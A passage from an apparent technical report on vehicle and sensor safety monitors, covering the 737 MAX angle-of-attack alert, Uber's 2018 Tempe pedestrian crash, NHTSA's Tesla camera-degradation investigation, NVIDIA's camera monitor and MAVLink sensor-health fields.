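In a statement of 29 April 2019, included in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* (2019), Boeing said that the alert was "not considered a safety feature" and was unnecessary for safe operation. A week later it called the alert "supplemental information only", because pilots' actions, checklists and training depend on other instruments.

This argument has some force for the pilots of Lion Air 610. The alert would probably have come on before MCAS first moved the tail, because the vane's readings were wrong from the start and MCAS works only after the crew retract the flaps. But the AOA DISAGREE checklist contained only a warning to expect errors in speed and altitude. It did not include switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, which would have stopped MCAS, and the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

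The alert might have been much more useful the night before. Mechanics had replaced the left vane on 28 October, and the same aircraft then flew from Bali to Jakarta with the false reading. That crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. They reported the faults shown on their displays, and the mechanics in Jakarta worked on those without testing the new vane. Indonesia's investigators counted the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the accident. Without the alert, the crew could not report that the vanes disagreed, and the mechanics lacked the most direct clue to the faulty one. The aircraft was on the ground at that point and could safely have stayed there until somebody found the fault.

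By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the alert would also have meant more to the pilots. A week after the Lion Air accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that a false angle of attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down. It listed AOA DISAGREE as one of the signs, but only for aircraft with the optional indicator. The Ethiopian investigators noted that the message did not appear on flight 302. The alert could have pointed the crew to the bulletin and might have saved time, but they switched off the stabiliser motor without it and still could not regain control. The case that the alert would have helped is therefore weaker here than in the Jakarta hangar.

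### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020. The new software compares the readings from the two vanes before MCAS can act. If they differ by too much, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the cockpit shows that it is off. MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

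Boeing also separated the alert from the indicator. All newly built aircraft would have a working alert, and airlines could activate it on older ones by following a service bulletin, according to Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019). The company did not charge for the change.

The redesigned MCAS is fail-closed because it can move the tail only when two vanes agree. Doing nothing is acceptable because European test pilots found that they could fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. A stall warning, however, must alert the pilots when its data become invalid, because silence leaves them thinking that all is well.

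A single faulty vane still disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. European regulators therefore asked Boeing to add a third value, calculated from other data such as the aircraft's speed and movement, so that the computers could outvote one wrong value and keep working.

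## Uber's test car in Tempe in 2018 and the object it could not classify

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Both 737 MAX crashes began with false sensor readings, but this car had reported no sensor faults and had first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software kept changing its classification of her. Whenever it classified her as an unknown object, it treated her as stationary, and it detected no danger of a collision until she was in front of the car.

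Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, radars, cameras and its own driving software. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, in the right of two through lanes. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

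### How the software predicted a path

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. To predict where the object would go, it combined a typical goal for that class with the object's *tracking history*, the positions where it had already detected the object. For example, the goal it assigned to a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane.

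If an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's history and treated it as new. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, says that the software did not treat such an object as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

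| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later entries) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and moving along the left lane |
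| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object, which would have worked if the object had stayed still. But the object was a woman walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room to pass her.

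The software could have worked out where she was going from her positions alone, without classifying her, but it had discarded the earlier ones. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar first detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she had moved roughly another 10 feet towards the car's lane in that time, a brisk walking pace of about 1.8 metres per second.

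### From "other" to "no conflict"

The classifier did not recognise the object, so "other" was a correct label. The mistake came in the next step. The collision check required a prediction of where the object would be a few seconds later, and the software used the object's current position. That position was outside the car's path, so the software found no conflict, just as it would have for a lamp post. The check passed without any warning that the software had no supported way to predict the motion of an unclassified object.

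The static rule doesn't explain the whole failure. For part of the approach, the software classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to predict that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. A cautious rule for "other" would not have caught this error, because the software had made a wrong prediction rather than failed to make one.

But the class switched between car and unknown object several times in about a second, which was itself a warning. Real objects do not change type that quickly, so the classifier evidently could not identify this one. The monitor could return "unknown" for any object whose class has not stayed the same for a full second. Under that rule, the woman would have counted as unknown from the first radar detection until about 1.6 seconds before impact.

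### A person walking towards the lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and its sensors detect an unknown object 100 metres ahead. The object is a person 5.6 metres to the left of the car's lane, walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second. When the car reaches her five seconds later, she will have walked 7 metres and be 1.4 metres inside the lane, in front of the car.

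One rule treats an unknown object as stationary. The other treats it as able to move towards the lane at up to 2 metres per second, and flags a possible conflict whenever it could reach the lane before the car passes. The last column gives the constant deceleration needed to stop before reaching the pedestrian, which is the car's speed squared divided by twice its distance from her.

| Time until car arrives | Person's distance from lane | "Static if unknown" | "Could move into the lane if unknown" | Braking needed to stop |
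|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5.6 m | No conflict | Could cover 10 m: conflict | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4 s | 4.2 m | No conflict | Could cover 8 m: conflict | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 2.8 m | No conflict | Could cover 6 m: conflict | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 1.4 m | No conflict | Could cover 4 m: conflict | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0 m | Conflict | Conflict | 10.0 m/s² |

Under the static rule, the car detects the conflict too late to stop. Tempe police measured the road's grip at the crash site and found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on average. Under the cautious rule, the car can start slowing five seconds ahead, gently enough that passengers would hardly mind. Uber's car was in almost the same position when its lidar first classed the woman as "other". The car was about 100 metres from her and travelling at 45 mph.

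At 100 metres, the cautious rule would also slow the car for an unrecognised rubbish bin or bush anywhere within 10 metres of the lane, and most streets are full of such things. Tracking history helps the car tell them from people. After half a second, the person has moved 0.7 metres and the bin has not moved, so the car can ease off the brake for the bin. It should still be careful about a motionless object right beside the lane, which could be a person about to step out.

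### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded to tell her that she needed to.

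If the danger remained after the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided that this would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

These rules hardly ever allowed hard braking in an emergency, which was defined as a situation that the car could not escape within its braking limits. Driving on for another second usually made the danger worse, because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that time. The car would therefore brake hard after the pause only if the danger had lessened, for example because the object had moved. In Tempe the danger had not lessened, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

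Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved the woman. The four seconds lost to bad path predictions mattered more than the pause. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because a limit on how fast the braking could build up kept it from reaching full strength for more than a second. With the higher limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

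Uber included the pause because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make violent manoeuvres to avoid them. This worry was reasonable, because a car that stops suddenly for no visible reason is easy to hit. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking.

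The NTSB accepted that a short pause might make technical sense in a system still under development. It objected that Uber had combined the pause with software that did not brake for collisions it could not prevent, which left fewer safeguards if the operator did nothing. False stops are also much less dangerous when the braking is gentle. Uber's software did not respond to the unknown object while mild braking would have been enough, then withheld braking because only hard braking was left.

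Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in needless hard braking. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about what would happen on a 45 mph road. It is also weak evidence about the problems false stops would cause across a whole fleet.

### The missing layers

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

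Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, repeated the scenario with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

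The last layer of protection was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the spot where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

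Uber relied on the operator as a safety monitor but had no working check on whether she was paying attention. A camera filmed her face, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, although Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The company had a technical team for system safety, but the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that the self-driving division had no separate operational safety division or safety manager.

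Boredom made the lapse more likely. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

### What the Board blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

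The Board addressed the disabled Volvo brakes, the one-second pause and the software's trouble with classification in its findings, but not in its official statement of cause. It found that disabling the brakes and restricting emergency braking had both increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that Uber had not adequately managed its software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

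This ranking makes sense if the safety of the whole test depended on the operator. But readers could take it to mean that Uber only needed a more careful employee. The software would have made the same predictions with anyone behind the wheel, and Uber had designed the test so that one distracted person was enough to make it fail.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions even when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It also braked in emergencies without a pause, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Braking could build up four times as fast as before.

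Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. It also worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority when both tried to brake. Each car again carried two employees. A new camera system monitored the person in the driver's seat, roughly as a watchdog monitors a computer. It sounded a chime if that person looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

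When Uber ran the crash data through a later version of its software, the software classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The engineers already knew about this crash when they made the changes, so the result shows that they had fixed this case, but it does not show how the software would handle a different unfamiliar object. An object that has just come into view also has no tracking history, so designers still have to choose what the software should assume about it.

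### Unknown objects in the current standards

ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard described earlier, deals with parts and software that malfunction. In Tempe the sensors worked and the software followed its design, but the design was inadequate. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the term *safety of the intended functionality*. BSI explains that the standard concerns dangerous behaviour caused by a system's performance limits or intended function rather than by a failure.

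The current edition, ISO (2022), dates from June 2022 and has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on the remaining risk from unknown ones. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, published by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, summarises the aim as proving that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

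The software did not recognise the woman, but Uber was familiar with the scenario of a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Under ISO 21448, a pedestrian crossing mid-block should therefore have been among the known scenarios that the developer had to test.

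UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and environment. The standard sets out the topics the argument must address. The second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

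Both standards call for developers to justify their design choices. For Uber's software, that would have included the assumption that an object it could not classify would stay where it was, which would have been hard to defend with evidence on a city street at night. But the value of a safety case depends on the quality of its reviewers, and a developer can overlook an assumption as easily when writing a safety case as when writing code.

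The revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a page from the German standards body DIN, and had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. The draft's scope, published in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, still describes a general framework for arguments and guidance on measures, so developers will probably have to keep choosing their own defaults for unknown objects.

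An autonomous car can also track obstacles without classifying them, by estimating which parts of the space around it are occupied and how they are moving. A woman pushing a bicycle is then detected as a solid shape moving towards the lane, however the classifier labels her. The method still depends on the sensors detecting that shape, and a camera that is dirty or blinded by glare may miss it.

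## Tesla's detector for degraded cameras, 2021 to 2026

A camera dazzled by a low sun still sends images, so it will pass a check that only detects missing ones. Since 2021, Tesla's driver-assistance system has relied on cameras alone, and separate software must detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether that software works. It has identified nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal, but has not decided whether the cars have a defect.

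### A valid picture with nothing in it

A computer that receives video can test the data link by checking that each frame arrived on time, has the right number of pixels and matches its checksum. These tests will detect a cut cable or a crashed camera, but an all-white frame passes them. The delivery robot's monitor would accept it too, because the report is recent, comes from a supported sensor and covers two million pixels.

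Glare produces such frames because a pixel can measure light only up to a maximum. Once the sun pushes a pixel to that maximum, a pedestrian in that part of the picture doesn't change its reading. A shorter exposure may recover the bright area, but it can turn the shadows black.

Fog and dust scatter light, so an object loses a fixed share of its contrast with every metre between it and the camera. If visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, roughly the least that a person can make out, then:

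remaining contrast = 0.02^(distance ÷ visibility)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 10 metres away keeps about 68% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 14%. The nearest road looks almost normal, but the road farther ahead, which matters at motorway speed, is a featureless grey. A check that measures the average sharpness of the image could therefore pass it.

A car can correct some of these problems itself. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency's first set of questions to Tesla, mentions wipers for rain, headlights for darkness and exposure compensation for bright light. The agency used the term "reduced visibility conditions" only for problems the car cannot correct.

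### Tesla's move to cameras only

The system under investigation is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar. It began dropping radar in May 2021, according to Electrek (2026), and also turned it off in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful signal. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to do the same.

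The point about noise has some merit, since radar may report a metal sign above the road as an obstacle, and software that trusts it will brake unnecessarily. But radar works through fog and dust much better than a camera does, and sunlight doesn't dazzle it. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera doesn't, the disagreement suggests that the camera may be blinded. Without radar, the software has to judge the cameras mainly from their own pictures. Extra cameras help only a little because the same fog surrounds them all, just as the same overflow stopped both of Ariane 5's navigation units.

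When Tesla began the change, it developed what NHTSA calls a *degradation detection system* and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Tesla later gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, calls the document particularly relevant to the detector's design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed.

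### What NHTSA found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use. In the one fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla hit a pedestrian. Tesla reported that crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

The agency first asked whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond to it properly. By 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to the detector, which it suspected of failing to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. This requirement is less demanding, because the car doesn't have to be able to drive through fog if it can detect when it is unable to do so.

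NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026. Its closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Where FSD never detected the vehicle, it failed at an earlier step than Uber's software in Tempe, which detected an object but could not classify it.

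Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean the update would have prevented them. The estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. One possible reason is that a detector that misses fog also leaves no record of it, so a search for visibility warnings would overlook the crashes in which the detector failed. In its 2024 letter, the agency asked for crashes including those where the car had detected poor visibility or a customer had alleged it. In its 2026 letter, it added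 conditions that came to light only in a later assessment.

Nine crashes don't show how often the detector fails, or whether FSD does worse than an unassisted driver in the same weather. Measuring the failure rate would require knowing how many times FSD drove into glare, fog or dust, and how many times the detector gave a timely warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance its cars covered in each driving mode, which would help in calculating an overall crash rate but would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

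### The investigation since March 2026

On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, its most thorough level of investigation and often a precursor to a recall. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million because it includes newer models. It raises concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

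The July letter contained 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and changes made to reduce false detections. The agency gave it until 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The agency has announced no recall or other outcome, and in October Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The agency's findings so far are concerns based on crash reports and Tesla's data, and it could still conclude that there is no defect.

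Little of Tesla's response to the investigation is public. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla's position has to be inferred from its public statements. In April 2025 it said that a new capability, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the degradation that glare causes. When someone complained that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sun, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website says that drivers must actively supervise the system and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD in Europe were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven cars,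 over 100 million kilometres.

Even if that figure is right, it doesn't answer NHTSA's question, because a system could be safer on average and still fail to warn its driver about fog. The claim about photon counting is more relevant. The name suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera's sensor instead of a picture already processed for viewing, which could reveal detail in very dark or bright areas. But a pixel at its maximum can't record any more detail, and no processing can restore light that fog kept from reaching the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the update.

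### Recognising blindness or requiring evidence of sight

A detector can look for signs that a camera is blinded, or it can look for evidence that the camera can still see. The two sound equivalent, but they treat an unfamiliar condition in opposite ways:

```
if picture resembles known fog, glare or dust: warn
if not (visible range >= range needed):        slow down or warn
```

Under the first rule, the designers have to collect examples of each kind of blindness, and the detector passes anything it does not recognise. It may recognise fog and glare but not wet leaves on the windscreen. Under the second rule, the software withholds permission without having to identify the leaves, because they hide the road and it can no longer show that it has a clear view. The same reversal made the robot in the earlier example stop for a NaN reading.

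NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla's detector follows the first rule. The agency asks how many of the examples used to train each of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", showed fog, glare or airborne dust. That would fit a program that learned to recognise bad visibility from labelled pictures, although Tesla's design may contain other checks. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. If the detector does follow the first rule, a complete answer would list its silent passes, but Tesla can list only the conditions it has thought of.

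The second rule needs a measure of how far the cameras can see. The software could use the greatest distance at which it has recently detected lane markings or other vehicles, and compare it with the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), its driver takes two seconds to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 60 metres before braking and another 75 while braking, so it needs 135 metres to stop. If the cameras can see only 100 metres, the car must slow to 55 mph to be able to stop in time. If they can see only 50 metres, the limit is about 34 mph. The car can therefore slow down gradually as fog thickens, which is probably better than suddenly handing control to a driver who is looking into the same fog.

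Two other kinds of evidence can support this measurement. Lane markings and road edges should show enough contrast in the part of the picture where the software expects them. The software's tracks of other vehicles should also be stable, since a vehicle that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished. A test for vanished vehicles might have helped in the additional crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, but it could not have helped where FSD never detected one.

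| Situation | Data link check | Detector trained on fog, glare and dust | Check that requires evidence of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera cable comes loose | Fails | Receives no picture | Withholds permission |
| Low sun fills the picture | Passes | Warns | Withholds permission |
| Wet leaves cover the view | Passes | May pass | Withholds permission |
| Light fog, 100 m visible at 67 mph | Passes | May pass | Slows the car |
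| Clear night, empty road without markings | Passes | Passes | May give a false alert |

### The price in false alerts

The last row shows the main weakness of requiring evidence. On a dark, empty road, the cameras may be working perfectly but have nothing distant to detect. Fresh snow can hide the lane markings, and new asphalt may not have any yet. In these cases, the software cannot distinguish a clear view with nothing to detect from a degraded one. Slowing down is sensible if the headlights don't reach far enough, but doing it on every unmarked road will annoy drivers.

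Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alerts because the detector checks so many frames. If it checked ten frames a second and wrongly rejected one clear frame in 10,000, it would raise 3.6 false alerts an hour. The designers could require ten rejected frames in a row before the detector responds, which would remove nearly all the isolated errors. But this would delay its response to real glare by about a second, during which a car at 67 mph travels about 30 metres.

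In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less insistent by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how well drivers still noticed the alert. If the old alert often sounded without good reason, softening it may have been a reasonable way to keep drivers from learning to ignore it, as the Metro's controllers had learned to ignore thousands of alarms. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message.

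The agency has also asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them caused the system to miss more real cases. This trade-off is hard to avoid when engineers adjust a single threshold, but a graded response makes it less severe. The car could slow by a few miles per hour when the evidence first weakens, and chime only when the driver has to act. A mistaken slowdown of that size would delay the trip by only a few seconds.

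### A measured detection rate

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, measured how often a monitor of this general kind catches a failure. Their simulated car used a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. The monitor checked only the network's output, not its inner workings. Its rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it remained in that area.

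The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or objects that partly hid the pedestrian. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%, and gave no false alarms in the ordinary runs. In one case, the car turned into a low sun and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised the alarm because somebody it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area, so it did not have to identify glare as the cause.

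In both missed cases, the network classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose to fix this with a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can apply that rule because it has a record of which figures are pedestrians, but a car on a real road has no such record and would need a second source of evidence, such as the figure's movement.

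Another gap in the original rule is that it applies only to objects the network has classified as pedestrians. If fog hides someone from the start, the network classifies nobody, and the rule accepts the empty list. Catching this failure would require a separate check of visible range.

The samples are also small. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. No false alarms in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a driver making two similar trips a day would get a false alarm every two or three weeks. The method also involves tuning the monitor's thresholds in advance on ordinary and difficult driving, and real roads will contain conditions that the simulator did not. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts from its own detector, including correct warnings, false warnings and misses, which would be much more informative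 if they became public.

### NVIDIA's learned baseline

*Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, a document from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a camera monitor with two modes. In LEARN mode, the monitor records a baseline of picture quality for each camera over a set time. In ACTIVE mode, it compares every frame with that baseline. It reports SENSOR_INVALID if the pictures differ greatly from normal, something covers or fogs the lens, the connection fails after several retries, or too much of the video data goes missing. It reports SENSOR_VALID when the pictures return to their normal range.

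Comparing pictures with a baseline comes closer than recognising fog to requiring evidence that the camera can see. If a spider builds a web across the lens, the pictures no longer look normal, and the monitor can report this without having been trained on spider webs. But a picture can look normal even when the camera can't see far enough. A thin haze, for example, might hide a distant person while leaving the picture within its usual range. If the lens was already dirty when the monitor learned the baseline, the dirt becomes part of that baseline.

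A baseline is also easier to learn for a camera that always views the same scene than for one on a car, which can pass from sunlight into a tunnel or from streets into a forest within minutes. A baseline broad enough to cover all these scenes may also include images blurred by light fog, while a narrow one will cause the monitor to reject normal images taken in tunnels.

In ACTIVE mode, the monitor fails closed at start-up. It reports each camera as invalid until the first real frames arrive and pass the comparison. NVIDIA warns users that this brief invalid report is expected and does not indicate a fault.

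In LEARN mode, the monitor reports nothing, so the program that receives its reports must treat each camera's condition as unknown. If the program only counts SENSOR_INVALID messages, every camera will appear healthy until learning ends, including one with its lens cap on. An operator can guard against this by keeping the machine stopped, or under separate supervision, until the baselines are complete.

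The documentation does not cover what happens if ACTIVE mode starts for a camera without a baseline. The camera might stay invalid because there is no baseline to compare its frames with. But loading the baselines is the first documented step of ACTIVE mode, so the monitor might also stop there and send no report. Only a required-check list that included the camera would then reveal the missing report.

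## Drone and robot software when a check does not report

The program that receives reports from NVIDIA's camera monitor has to detect when one is missing. The same is true of much open-source software for drones and robots, where different teams often write the programs that send and receive reports. For example, one team writes a lidar driver, another writes the program that collects health reports, and a third writes the program that decides whether to move. If the teams make different assumptions about what a missing report means, the system can treat it as a passed check even though each program works as intended.

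### Present, enabled and healthy

Many drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. Its status message, SYS_STATUS, has three bits for each sensor, which show whether the sensor is present, enabled and healthy. A health bit of 0 means an error and 1 means healthy, but the field descriptions give no health value for a sensor that is absent or disabled, so the autopilot's developers can choose either.

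| Situation | Present | Enabled | Healthy | Software that reads only "healthy" | Software that reads all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working lidar | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |
| Faulty lidar | 1 | 1 | 0 | fail | fail |
| Lidar switched off, health bit left at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | pass | unknown |
| No lidar, health bit left at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | pass | unknown |
| No lidar, health bit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | unknown |

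If the health bit is left at 1, software that reads only that bit will treat a switched-off or missing lidar as healthy and give no warning. If the bit is set to 0, the ground station shows an error for a sensor the drone doesn't have, and an operator who sees that error every day will learn to ignore it.

Reading all three bits solves this only if the software also has a required-check list of the sensors this drone needs and refuses to fly unless all three bits are 1 for each sensor. The drone's builder has to supply the list. If a cable comes loose before start-up, the autopilot may find no lidar and report it as absent, as it would on a drone that never had one.

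Documentation can also make the three fields hard to tell apart. A copy of an older MAVLink header file, Rust Digger's *mavlink msg sys status*, describes the health bits as "not enabled" and "enabled". A programmer who relied on that comment would think a health bit of 1 meant only that the sensor was switched on.

The message also has no room left in its original three 32-bit fields, so newer equipment such as a parachute needs a second set of three. A ground station that reads only the original set will show nothing about the parachute, whether it works or not.

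### When "unknown" is an ordinary number

MAVLink reserves certain numbers to mean that a measurement is unavailable. Whether a simple test then fails open or closed depends on which number the designers reserved and whether the test checks for values above or below a limit.

| Measurement | Number that means "no data" | Simple test | What happens without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites visible | 255 | Refuse take-off if below 6 | Take-off goes ahead |
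| GPS dilution of precision (lower is better) | 65,535 | Refuse take-off if above 200 | Drone stays on the ground |
| Battery voltage | 65,535 millivolts | Land if below 14,000 | Drone keeps flying |
| Battery remaining | −1% | Land if below 20% | Drone lands |

A drone with no battery data will land if its software tests the percentage and keep flying if it tests the voltage. Neither test looks wrong in the code. The remedy is to check that the reading is valid before testing it, as with NaN.

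The GPS message's field for the drone's heading is designed more carefully. A value of 0 means that this GPS unit doesn't provide a heading, and 65,535 means that it should but currently can't. Software can therefore ignore a feature the drone never had and still react to the loss of one it relies on. Because 0 is already taken, the unit has to send north as 36,000 hundredths of a degree.

The same message has a field for position uncertainty in millimetres, but its description reserves no number for missing data. The field was added in MAVLink's second version, and when an older sender leaves it out, the receiver sets it to zero, which looks like a perfectly accurate position.

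### Arming checks and the settings that skip them

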